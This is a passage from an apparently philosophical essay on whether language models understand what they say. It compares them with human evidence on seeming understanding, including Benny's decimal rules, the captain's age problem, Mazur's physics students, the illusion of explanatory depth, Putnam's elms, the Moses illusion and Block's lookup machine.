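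These people were wrong about what had prompted their solution, but they had solved an unfamiliar problem by seeing how a weight, a cord and a swing would work together. That is evidence of understanding by any ordinary standard, and their mistake about the hint does not weaken it. The manager in the earlier example could likewise be an excellent judge of experience, and the applicant could have had too little of it. A reason that did not produce a decision may still be a good reason, and giving reasons after the fact may be useful.

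The human evidence therefore gives the parity argument some support, but only for one failing. If a language model solves a problem and then misdescribes how it did so, that evidence is a reason not to infer that the model failed to understand the problem. The evidence does not show whether models misdescribe themselves more often than people do, or whether they have anything like the advantage that Morris's choosers had over observers.

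Some mistaken self-explanations are evidence that a person misunderstands the subject, because they contain claims about it. If one of Maier's participants had said that she tied on the weight to make the cord longer, she would have been wrong about pendulums as well as about herself, because she would have shown that she did not understand what the weight was for.

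## Right answers without a grasp of the subject

Maier's participants understood the pendulum but could not say what had made them think of it. Benny, a twelve-year-old American schoolboy in the early 1970s, could by contrast explain exactly how he reached his answers in mathematics, but his explanations showed that he did not understand decimals or fractions. His teacher nevertheless thought him one of her best mathematics pupils. He is a good example of step 1 of the parity argument, that people often seem to understand when they do not.

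### Benny's rules

Benny's school taught mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and had to score at least 80% on a test before moving on. Benny had used it since second grade and completed more units than most of his class. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) describes visiting the class to help struggling pupils, talking to Benny about his work, and hearing him say that 2/10 as a decimal is 1.2.

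Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom one and then putting in a decimal point. He knew that 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all come to 1.5 under this rule, and saw nothing wrong with it.

To add or multiply decimals, he ignored the decimal points, worked with whole numbers, then counted the decimal places in the question and put the same number in the answer. This rule is correct for multiplication. It gives .7 × .5 = .35 and 8 × .4 = 3.2, and a page of such exercises would earn full marks. For addition, it gives .3 + .4 = .07 instead of .7. His rules for adding fractions depended on the denominators. If they were the same, he kept the denominator and added the top numbers, so 3/10 + 4/10 = 7/10, which is right. If they were different, he might add the denominators as well, giving 2/1 + 1/2 = 3/3, which equals 1 instead of 2½.

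Pupils took a separate test for each skill, so Benny could pass a test using a rule that worked only for that type of problem. An aide checked his answers against a key that listed only one form of each answer, then handed the work straight back to him. His teacher would hear of a difficulty only if he raised it. Benny knew that 2/4 and 1/2 are equal, and that he would lose the mark if he wrote the one that was not in the key. He concluded that his other rejected answers were also right, only in the wrong form. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to fit. He agreed that this was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

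Benny applied his methods consistently, could justify them, and did not change them under pressure, so he was not guessing. Erlwanger spent some weeks teaching him, with an emphasis on understanding, and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now correctly turned 29/10 into 2.9 and 8/100 into .08. But he still thought that .3 + .4 was .07, while 3/10 + 4/10, the same sum written in fractions, was .7, because the second one had no decimals in it.

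Benny is only one boy, and people remember him because he is surprising. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite him. About a quarter of the citations use him to show that correct answers do not imply understanding. His case shows that a student can give correct answers without understanding, but we need studies of whole classes to know whether this is usual.

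### The captain's age

*Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), from IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, reports one of the best-known classroom studies. A team member gave 97 pupils, mostly aged seven to nine, this problem: if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, how old is the captain? Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers.

The team then wrote six more problems of this kind and gave them to 13 classes. Of the 171 younger pupils, 127 (74%) took the problems seriously, compared with 23 of the 118 pupils aged about nine to eleven (19%). The team also describes the older group's share as about a third, possibly because that figure includes pupils who gave an age but expressed doubts. One child who answered that the captain was 26 added that they could not see what sheep had to do with a captain.

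These children knew that livestock does not determine anyone's age. They were probably following the unwritten rules of the classroom. A teacher who sets a problem normally wants a number and has supplied the information needed to find it. A pupil who relies on this only has to decide what to do with the numbers. The team told another child that he had ten red pencils in his left pocket and asked how old he was. He answered 20. When they pointed out that he knew he was not 20, he replied that it was their fault for not giving him the right numbers.

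Pupils also had ways of choosing which calculation to do. A girl working out a shepherd's age from 125 sheep and 5 dogs rejected the sum, 130, and the difference, 120, as too big and settled on the quotient, 25. When the American mathematics educator Robert Kaplinsky tried the shepherd problem on a class, one student divided because the question did not contain the words "sum", "difference" or "product". In a French class of 28, nine pupils said they could not work out a captain's age from a problem about sheep falling into the water, but then deduced from seven rows of four tables that their teacher was 28. Neither problem can be solved, but 28 is a believable age for a teacher, and one of the nine remarked that the second problem was less silly than the first.

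IREM de Grenoble put some of the blame on textbooks. In one exercise, French armies had won 624 battles in 26 years, and pupils had to work out how many they had won each year. The expected answer was 24, as if armies won battles at a steady rate. A pupil who has done many exercises like this has learned not to ask whether the calculation suits the situation.

Answers to the captain's age problem are weaker evidence than Benny's answers that a pupil does not understand the subject. Most of these pupils could add and divide, and they knew how ages work. Like Turing when he worked out a voltage in a hurry, they did not use what they knew. Their answers do show that a child can produce a neat calculation without making sense of the question.

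The problem reappeared in 2018 in an examination for ten- and eleven-year-olds in the Chinese city of Nanchong. Wu, in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak*, reports that officials defended it as a test of critical thinking. Some pupils passed that test, including one quoted in Newsweek's *Can You Solve It?* who reasoned that the captain must be at least 18 because the law does not let minors operate a vessel. Another added up the animals and answered 36, explaining that the captain was a narcissist who had matched the number of animals to his age. This pupil had evidently noticed that the sum made no sense but still gave it as the answer.

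### Physics students who can calculate

Eric Mazur had taught introductory physics at Harvard for six years, to very good reviews, when he read research that alarmed him. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls that students elsewhere could recite Newton's third law, which says that two objects always push on each other with equal and opposite forces. But when asked about a heavy truck hitting a light car, many insisted that the truck exerted the larger force. Mazur did not believe his own students would make this mistake, so he gave them the researchers' test. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on the test than on their midterm, which covered far harder material.

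Mazur then began to set pairs of examination questions on the same topic. In one pair, from 1991, students answered the harder-looking question by setting up and solving two equations to find a current and a voltage in a circuit with two batteries. The other question showed three identical bulbs connected in series to a battery, with a switch that lets the current bypass the third bulb. Students had to say what would happen to the bulbs, the current, the voltages and the power when the switch was closed. This needs almost no calculation. If each bulb has resistance *R* and the battery supplies a voltage *V*, the current rises by half, from *V*/3*R* to *V*/2*R*, so the first two bulbs get brighter, and the third goes out.

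Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation question and 4.9 on the bulb question. About half did roughly as well on one as on the other, but 39% did substantially worse on the bulb question and only 9% did substantially worse on the calculation. Some scored 10 on the calculation and zero on the bulb question. More than 40% of students believed that closing the switch left the battery's current unchanged and split it in two.

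The averages may exaggerate the difference, because the bulb question had five parts and that single mistake lost students most of the marks. But a student who thinks the battery supplies the same current whatever is connected to it has misunderstood something basic about circuits, even if they can solve the equations. Mazur found the same tendency in many other pairs of questions that semester.

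Many students solve problems by a method that can produce right answers without a grasp of the subject. *Impact of Context-Rich, Multifaceted Problems on Students' Attitudes Towards Problem-Solving* (2008) reports that more than half of the physics students describing their own approach at the start of a semester mentioned looking for an equation with the same variables as the quantities in the question. This can work well on textbook problems because they supply a list of quantities, which the bulb question did not.

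The test Mazur gave his class was the forerunner of the more widely used *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), which has 29 multiple-choice questions about force and motion that require no calculation. Each question offers a Newtonian answer alongside wrong answers based on common sense, such as the idea that a moving object must contain a force that keeps it going. Physics professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw how their students did. Hestenes and colleagues treat 80% as the score at which a person thinks about force as Newton did. The table shows average scores in conventionally taught courses.

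| Course | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular physics | 27% | 48% |
| Arizona high schools, honours physics | 33% | 56% |
| Arizona State University | 52% | 63% |
| Harvard, regular course | not given | 77% |

With five options for each question, a person who guessed throughout would average 20%, so the regular high-school pupils began not far above that.

Students can also answer wrongly because they misread the question. In interviews with 16 graduate students, ten had moderate to severe difficulty understanding English text, often because they overlooked prepositions. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two questions that people kept misreading. Heller and Huffman, who analysed which questions people tend to get right or wrong together, also urge caution in interpreting the scores. Scores can also overstate understanding. In interviews with 20 high-school pupils,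 those who had the right concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but those who lacked it fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore regard any score below about 80% as an upper limit on how much a student understands.

### Sorting problems by what they look like

Students who choose a method by how a problem looks would expect to solve similar-looking problems in similar ways. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The students had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on slopes in one group and problems about rotating objects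 in another. The doctoral students grouped the problems by physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems had no objects in common. They also took longer, averaging 45 seconds a problem compared with 30.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared but different laws applied. One pair differed only in the final question. A novice sorted the problems by their objects. He also put two under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers intended. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between, since he recognised problems about forces but divided them by their objects.

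Two other novices, who had both earned A grades in mechanics, described how they would approach the same problems. In one problem a block falls onto a spring, and the question is how far the spring will compress. From one novice's remarks, Chi and colleagues reconstruct a plan that starts from two familiar objects, each with its own equation. Gravity pulls on the block with a force *Mg*, the spring pushes back with a force *kx*, and he set the two equal. This gives the compression at which the block would eventually come to rest, but the spring compresses further than that before the block bounces back. An expert saw that the energy the block loses in falling goes into the spring, so that for a fall of height *h* onto the spring

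*Mg*(*h* + *x*) = ½*kx*².

If a one-kilogram block falls half a metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the first approach gives a compression of about one centimetre, and the second gives about eleven.

A sample this small can't support general conclusions about experts and novices. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, repeated the sorting with 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Their beginners did better than the original eight, half of whom had made a group for slopes and none for Newton's second law. When one class sorted the seven surviving problems from the original study along with 18 others, 19% used slopes as a category for those seven and 18% used Newton's second law.

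Still, students in the more mathematical of the introductory courses put an average of only 34% of the problems into groups based on the right principle, and those in a less mathematical course averaged 19%. Many beginners did as well as some of the graduate students, while the professors did much better than both. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that even experts, who relied mainly on principles when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, did worse when the problems looked misleadingly alike.

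### Keeping the principle and changing the surface

These researchers used much the same method: they took a problem that a person could solve, changed its surface but kept the principle, and checked whether the person could still solve it. Benny's problems changed from decimals to fractions, and those given to Mazur's students changed from equations to light bulbs. The captain's age problem does the reverse, keeping the surface of an arithmetic problem but removing the connection that would make the arithmetic relevant. Someone who grasps the subject should give the same answer when only the surface changes and a different one when only the principle changes, whereas pattern-matching on superficial features tends to produce the opposite.

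Many examinations don't distinguish understanding from memorisation. Feynman sat in on a lecture at a Brazilian engineering school in which students took down, word for word, that two bodies are equivalent if equal torques (twisting forces) produce equal acceleration. Nobody gave an example, such as a door being harder to push open with weights near its outer edge than with the same weights near the hinge. A student told Feynman that the examination would include the question of when two bodies are equivalent, and that the answer would be the sentence in the student's notes. Someone who had only memorised that sentence would get the same mark as someone who understood it.

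Feynman went on to tell an audience of Brazilian professors and officials that students learned only what a word meant in terms of other words from a textbook's definition of triboluminescence, the light some crystals give off when crushed. He would have told students to crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark and look for a bluish flash.

One weakness of the method is that a new surface can make a problem harder, for example if students misread it, so someone who understands the principle may fail. Another is that students can become familiar with the new versions. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorise the answers to the Force Concept Inventory as easily as anything else, after which their scores mean little. Examiners therefore need several variations that students have not practised, and must ask for reasons as well as answers. Researchers now test language models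 in similar ways, by adding irrelevant details to word problems or by asking follow-ups to keystone questions, which a person could answer correctly only if they understood the concept.

### How common it is, and whether people grow out of it

Nobody has measured how common it is in general for people to give right answers without grasping the subject, and the figures vary with the subject and the question. Lillian McDermott, who studied how people learn physics, asked people to rank the bulbs in some simple circuits by brightness. About 15% of high-school physics teachers and about 15% of university science staff outside physics answered correctly, compared with about 70% of postdoctoral researchers and graduate teaching assistants in physics. Those who went wrong often thought that bulbs use up current, though many of them could also state that current is conserved.

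More conventional practice does not seem to help much. *Teaching vs. learning* cites a survey by Richard Hake of 62 courses with 6,542 students, which found that traditional lectures and homework produced relatively small gains on the Force Concept Inventory. Kim and Pak (2002) reported their result in the title of their paper, *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*. In *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics*, researchers showed low-performing students the solution to a difficult problem, then gave them a similar calculation and a question about the concepts behind it. Students who could do the calculation were no more likely to understand the concepts.

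Some evidence suggests that people outgrow the condition. Far fewer of the older French pupils calculated the captain's age, although the team compared different children instead of following the same ones as they grew up. Hestenes and colleagues believe that physics majors tend to lose the common misconceptions about force, which few of them can remember having held. But physics majors may not be typical, since students who never grasped mechanics are less likely to continue. Some misconceptions also last into graduate school. Of the 16 graduate students Hestenes interviewed, only two showed a perfect understanding of everything in the Inventory, and three did not understand Newton's third law.

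Students also do not always improve as they advance. In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two distant events. *The challenge of changing deeply-held student beliefs about the relativity of simultaneity* reports that, after traditional teaching, about 45% of introductory students answered a question on this correctly, but only about 30% of advanced undergraduates did. About two hours of tutorials aimed at the underlying difficulty raised these figures to 60% and 70%, though the numbers of students were small.

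Mazur also found that his teaching method made a difference. He began to interrupt his lectures with short conceptual questions, which students answered alone and then argued about with their neighbours. In 1990, the last year of his old course, the class averaged 78% on the Force Concept Inventory after two months. The average rose to 85% in 1991 and 92% by 1997. He also gave the 1991 class his 1985 final examination, and the average rose from 63 to 69, although he now spent less time on solving problems. These were different groups of students, so the method may not account for all of the improvement. But the results suggest that many people who calculate without understanding could learn to understand, though they may never need to if their teachers ask only for calculations.

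### Partial understanding

It may be too harsh to say that these people had no understanding. Benny knew that a half plus a quarter is three quarters, and he thought of 2/4 as two quarters in money, or 50 cents. According to Leatham and Winiecke, Erlwanger later stopped using terms such as "misconception" and "lack of understanding" because they reflected an adult's view of the child's work. Hestenes and colleagues point out that common-sense beliefs about motion are reasonable hypotheses based on experience, and that Galileo and Newton held some of them. A student who thinks the truck pushes harder than the car is wrong about the forces but right that the car suffers more, because an equal force changes the motion of a lighter object more.

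Partial understanding is the better description, provided that one says which part is understood. Otherwise it could apply to anyone who has ever got an answer right. Changing the surface of a problem helps to identify the part, because it shows which changes a person can handle. During his remedial lessons, Benny measured himself at 157.5 centimetres and a friend at 145.5. He knew that together they came to 303.0 centimetres, but his rule for adding decimals gave 30.30. This bothered him, and he looked for an explanation. He understood how lengths add up but had not connected this with the decimals in his exercises.

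Step 1 of the parity argument should therefore say that people often seem to understand more than they do. The evidence supports this claim, but the claim does not help the argument excuse machines. Failing when only the surface of a problem changes is stronger evidence against understanding than a mistaken self-explanation, because people who know the subject well fail in this way less often, as McDermott's physicists and Mason and Singh's professors show. When Mazur discovered how many of his students had misunderstood circuits, he concluded that they understood less than their marks had led him to believe, even though the mistake was common. If similar evidence should lead to similar conclusions, we should also conclude that a language model that solves the equations but fails on the bulbs understands circuits less well than its correct answers suggest, unless it differs from the students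 in a relevant way.

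## Borrowed words, inattentive reading and the feeling of understanding

Mazur's students were still learning their subject, but competent adults also seem to understand more than they do, even about everyday things. They use zips they cannot explain, talk about diseases they could not diagnose, and answer questions without noticing mistakes in them. All of this supports step 1 of the parity argument, but the causes differ. Someone who cannot explain a zip has probably never known how it works, while someone who overlooks a mistake in a question may know the right version.

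### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, then had them explain a few. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated the items again.

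People rated their understanding of an item lower after explaining it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. In two of their studies, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (0.49), so the average rating afterwards was lower than roughly two-thirds of the initial ratings.

In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson asked 69 students to rate their understanding of twelve household devices, explain six of them and then rate all twelve again. Their average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Students lowered their ratings more when their explanations contained fewer causal steps, which suggests that the new ratings partly reflected real gaps in understanding. But 3.40 is still near the middle of the scale, so the students still thought they understood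 the devices to some extent.

This overconfidence depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found it for devices and natural phenomena. It was much weaker for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films, and absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia finds out when they try to name it, but people can use a zip for decades without discovering that they don't know how the teeth lock.

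Ratings may fall partly because people change their idea of what they are rating. The original instructions asked how well they understood each item, and a person who knows what a zip is for might reasonably answer "quite well". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, and would be annoyed to hear about short-range radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their grasp of the physical workings. For those students, the illusion disappeared for an air pump and shrank for a zip.

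People also seem to rate anything lower the second time. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, told people in advance to consider whether they could explain each step, then had some explain one of six devices and the rest copy out a description of a bedroom.

| What people did between ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the device they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 |
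| Explained a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| Copied out a description of a bedroom | 3.56 | 3.37 |

Copying lowered people's ratings about half as much as explaining did. In a further experiment, which included topics such as earthquakes and trade with China, people who explained a topic lowered their rating of it by 0.21, while those who only copied lowered theirs by 0.15. Explaining how a piano works also made people less confident about helicopters, so people may lower a rating because they have become more modest in general, rather than because they have found a particular gap in their understanding.

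The ratings are only people's opinions of themselves, so mistakes are better evidence. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested what people know about bicycles. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that in one of her studies 40% of participants, many of them students who rarely cycled, made at least one basic error. Some people in her research put the chain around both wheels, or joined the wheels with a rigid bar. Either arrangement would prevent the rider from steering.

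Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, draw a more radical conclusion from such findings. They deny that understanding something consists in having a theory of it stored in the mind. Psychologists usually suppose that people who understand something do have such a theory, but that it is sketchier than they thought. If Myers and Chater are right, failing to explain how a zip works is weaker evidence of not understanding it than it seems, and it might be fairer to ask someone to fix a jammed one. But this would not excuse the errors about bicycles, since a person who thinks the chain goes around both wheels will make mistakes when repairing a bicycle as well as when drawing one.

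### Who has the illusion, and what follows from losing it

Education does not remove the illusion, but may shift it to different topics. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday ones, such as how WiFi works. In Gaviria and Corredor's own earlier work, people overestimated most on topics they felt they ought to know about. This effect did not appear when they tested for it again with 255 students, using events from their country's history. They also had some students memorise patterns of dots and syllables while rating themselves, to see whether distraction would increase the illusion. The distraction had no direct effect, although students who did badly on the memory tasks tended to overestimate more.

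A more famous claim has replicated less well. Fernbach and colleagues reported in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) that people who tried to explain how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. FORRT's page on the paper, part of a register of replications, lists two later attempts, from 2021 and 2023, and classes both as failures. In the 2021 attempt, people did rate their understanding lower after explaining the policies, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

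One proposed cause of the illusion is that people confuse what they know with what others know. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their own understanding of some scientific information at 3.11 on average when they heard that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they heard that scientists did not. Hearing that someone else understands a thing doesn't explain how it works. But people were also more likely to believe the thing existed when scientists understood it (3.13 against 2.73), so some of the low ratings may have come from people who doubted there was anything to understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI have a similar effect, because people feel they already know what they can easily look up.

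Still, relying on other people's knowledge is usually sensible. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2012) suggests that scientists' explanations may have gaps much like everyone else's, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. Two philosophers argued in the 1970s that ordinary speakers do something similar whenever they use a word.

### Elms, beeches and arthritis

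In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was roughly that of a large deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, and he would have been wrong if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm. If the idea in a speaker's mind settled what his words meant, as Locke thought, "elm" and "beech" would have meant the same thing whenever Putnam used them.

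Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy and wear gold, but only a few need to know how to test whether a ring is gold, and everyone else can ask them when in doubt. The whole community shares the word "gold", and the experts' tests help to determine what it applies to even when a non-expert uses it.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for instance that it stiffens the joints and that cancer of the liver is worse. The man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

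Burge then supposed that the same man had grown up among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. His body, his experiences and his words to the doctor are the same as before, but what he says is now true. A false belief and a true one about the same thigh cannot be the same belief. Since the man himself has not changed, Burge concluded that the difference comes from how the people around him use the word.

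The man's reaction to the doctor is important evidence that he had been thinking about arthritis all along. He treated the doctor as someone who knew more than he did about the same disease, rather than insisting that his own word covered thighs too. If the two had been using the word for different things, they would have had no disagreement for the doctor to settle.

Some philosophers resist this step. Tim Crane has argued that the man had his own concept, which covered both joints and thighs, and was mistaken only about which word expresses it. If so, his belief about his thigh may have been true. But on Crane's account the man still meant something definite, so it doesn't support the view that he was making meaningless noises.

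Both philosophers thought such borrowing had limits. Putnam imagined someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, and remarked that there would be little point in discussing tigers with him. The community expects speakers to know roughly what a tiger looks like, though it does not expect them to tell elms from beeches. Burge considered a person who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. If he says he had an orangutan for breakfast, we should not conclude that he believes he swallowed an ape.

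These examples show that people who call talk empty may be making either of two complaints, that the speaker means nothing by a word or that the speaker knows little about the thing it stands for. Feynman's Brazilian students knew only a textbook definition of triboluminescence. On Putnam's account, their word still referred to the light from crushed crystals, because they were using the physicists' word and it refers to that light. They meant something by it, and could have said something true or false with it, but they understood hardly any of the physics. Locke's comparison of such speakers to parrots is therefore too harsh about what they mean, though it may still be fair about how little they understand.

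Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could borrow meanings in the same way. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that a machine that exchanged text with people, but could neither perceive apples nor do anything with them, would not be talking about apples. An opponent can answer that Putnam could not recognise elms either, and that a language model learns its words from people who use them to talk about the world. Putnam, however, could have asked a botanist to show him an elm. Even if a model's words do refer to elms, the model may know as little about elms as Putnam did, or much more.

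### Moses and the ark

Putnam lacked the knowledge to tell an elm from a beech, so looking harder would not have helped him. People also make mistakes when they have all the knowledge they need. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 81% answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's.

People do not make this mistake when the question names Nixon instead. Like Noah, Moses is an Old Testament figure who received instructions from God and whose story involves a lot of water. Readers seem to check that the name roughly fits the rest of the question, and Moses fits well enough. Later experiments found that people still miss many such substitutions even when they know that some questions contain errors.

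The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues have argued that much ordinary comprehension works like this. They call it "good enough" processing because people often settle for an interpretation that suits the occasion without working through the whole sentence. In Ferreira's experiments, people misinterpreted sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" roughly a quarter of the time, but almost never misinterpreted the active version, "The man bit the dog". The passive is harder to work out, so people were more inclined to rely on what dogs and men usually do.

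An even stranger example is the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that doctors should treat every head injury, however slight, but it literally means that we can ignore every one of them. "No missile is too small to be banned" has the same grammar, and it means that we can ban every missile, however small. Many people still hear the sensible meaning of the head injury sentence even after someone has explained the literal one.

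These errors resemble those of students who choose a method based on how a physics problem looks, but the readers' shortcut relies on sound knowledge. Readers know that dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, and that injuries need treatment. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks about Moses and the ark has most likely confused two names, so "two" is a helpful answer to the question they meant to ask.

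### Babbling and skimming

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much human talk needs very little understanding. His essay "Better Babblers" (2017) draws on eighteen years of marking students' work. He tries to teach a structure of concepts, but he believes the median student mostly learns which words go together and which combinations sound good. When he sets a question where the concepts give one answer and familiar associations suggest another, most students get it wrong.

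Economics students learn, for example, that price ceilings cause shortages. A student who has learned only that the two phrases go together will predict a shortage whenever a question mentions a price ceiling, even if the ceiling is £3 for bread that sells for £2. That ceiling has no effect, and a student who understands why ceilings cause shortages will first check whether the ceiling is below the market price.

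Hanson calls talk that relies mainly on such associations babbling, and thinks it is enough for most small talk, for inspirational lectures and for pundits on subjects they have not studied. He does not consider it meaningless, which fits what Putnam and Burge say about borrowed words. His evidence is one teacher's impression, with no count of students or questions. That impression agrees with the physics teachers' measurements where the two overlap, but nobody has measured how much polite conversation is babble.

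In 2019 Sarah Constantin applied Hanson's idea to readers. OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in the style of a news report, a fantasy novel or a school essay. The samples OpenAI had chosen to publish looked normal when Constantin skimmed them, but she found absurdities when she read them carefully. One described four-horned unicorns that scientists had named after their single distinctive horn. In another, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. A third gave the volume of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimetres, almost a thousand times too small.

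GPT-2 is outdated, and its mistakes do not show what current models can do. Constantin's essay has held up better as a description of readers. She noticed the nonsense in a sample about Spanish history, a subject that interested her, but found nothing wrong with a sample about video games because she had stopped paying attention. She concluded that people who are not concentrating do not use the kind of reasoning that distinguishes human intelligence, and that a machine without it could fool them.

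One reader of the essay gave an explanation that was kinder to people. We often fail to notice a repeated "the" because we correct it automatically, and perhaps we correct larger mistakes in the same way, so that skimmers turn a muddled text into a sensible picture of what the writer must have meant. Another reader said he had done something like this with Constantin's examples and had assumed the writer was sloppy. To repair the sentence about the mist, a reader has to know that dusk does not directly follow morning, and then either supply a day in between or suppose that the writer chose the wrong word. GPT-2 did not need to know any of this to write the sentence. If readers do repair text in this way, they supplied much of the sense they found in GPT-2's stories.

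Experiments support this account for single sentences. People who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" take it to mean the more likely event, that the dog bit the man. In 2013 Edward Gibson and colleagues gave people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Many took this to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had left out "to". People were more willing to make such repairs when a smaller slip would explain the sentence. This is what one would expect if readers infer, perhaps without realising it, what the writer probably meant.

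The repair theory does not explain everything. Constantin's eyes glazed over during the sample about video games, and she may have formed no picture of it at all. Repair also has a drawback, since a reader who silently corrects a mistake cannot point it out, and spotting errors is one way people show that they understand. Someone who answers "two" has used real knowledge of the flood story to correct the question without noticing its mistake.

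### Lacking a capacity and not using it

A person who has a capacity but hasn't used it should do better when conditions improve, even if nobody teaches them anything. Someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses will usually say "Noah" if you ask who built the ark. More time, a warning or a reward for accuracy can also help. A person who lacks the capacity will keep failing until they learn something new.

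By this standard, most people who explain zips badly do not understand them very well, since experimenters give them time and ask for their best explanation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that their students knew more than they were writing down, so they had some of them compare the device with similar objects first, expecting this to produce deeper explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and the students' ratings of their own understanding fell even further.

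Hanson's students were probably trying too, since they wanted good marks. Some of Constantin's own examples do not fit her diagnosis either. She mentions acquaintances who looked for flaws in GPT-2's text when asked and found none, and job applicants who impressed her in conversation, most of whom could not solve a simple mathematics problem. Few people stop paying attention during a job interview. These people more likely lacked a skill than failed to concentrate.

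Putnam could not recognise an elm, however hard he concentrated. But he knew that elms and beeches were different trees, that other people could tell them apart, and that he should defer to them. This modest understanding allowed him to find out more. A speaker who did not know there was anything to find out would be in a worse position, even if his sentences about elms were just as good.

The test can be hard to apply fairly. A warning can give away the answer as well as prompt attention. If you tell people that the question about Moses contains a wrong name, they have only one name to suspect. Some capacities are also hardly worth having because they appear only under very favourable conditions. For example, a proofreader may know the rules of spelling well, but he is of little use if he finds mistakes only after someone tells him which line to check.

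We can give a language model the same test. If it answers a trick question wrongly but corrects itself when asked to check, with no hint about what is wrong, the first answer is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge. If it keeps making the mistake however carefully we ask, its defenders cannot excuse it by comparing it to people who accept that Moses took the animals onto the ark, because most of those people could have said that Noah built it.

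## Pattern-matching in reasoning, and whether it rules out understanding

People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark have matched the question to the familiar story of Noah without checking the name. Critics say that language models do little besides pattern-matching, and defenders such as Rowe reply that people mostly pattern-match too. Neither claim means much unless the speaker says which kind of pattern-matching they mean, because the term covers everything from looking up a stored answer to recognising that two very different problems involve the same physical law.

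### From stored answers to abstract structure

The crudest kind of matching is looking up the answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up each reply. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has only so many words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposed that programmers had listed every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the examiner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

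This machine could answer Turing's questions about spring days and Christmas as well as his imaginary witness did. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any clever pun it made would belong to the programmer who had thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves to the other.

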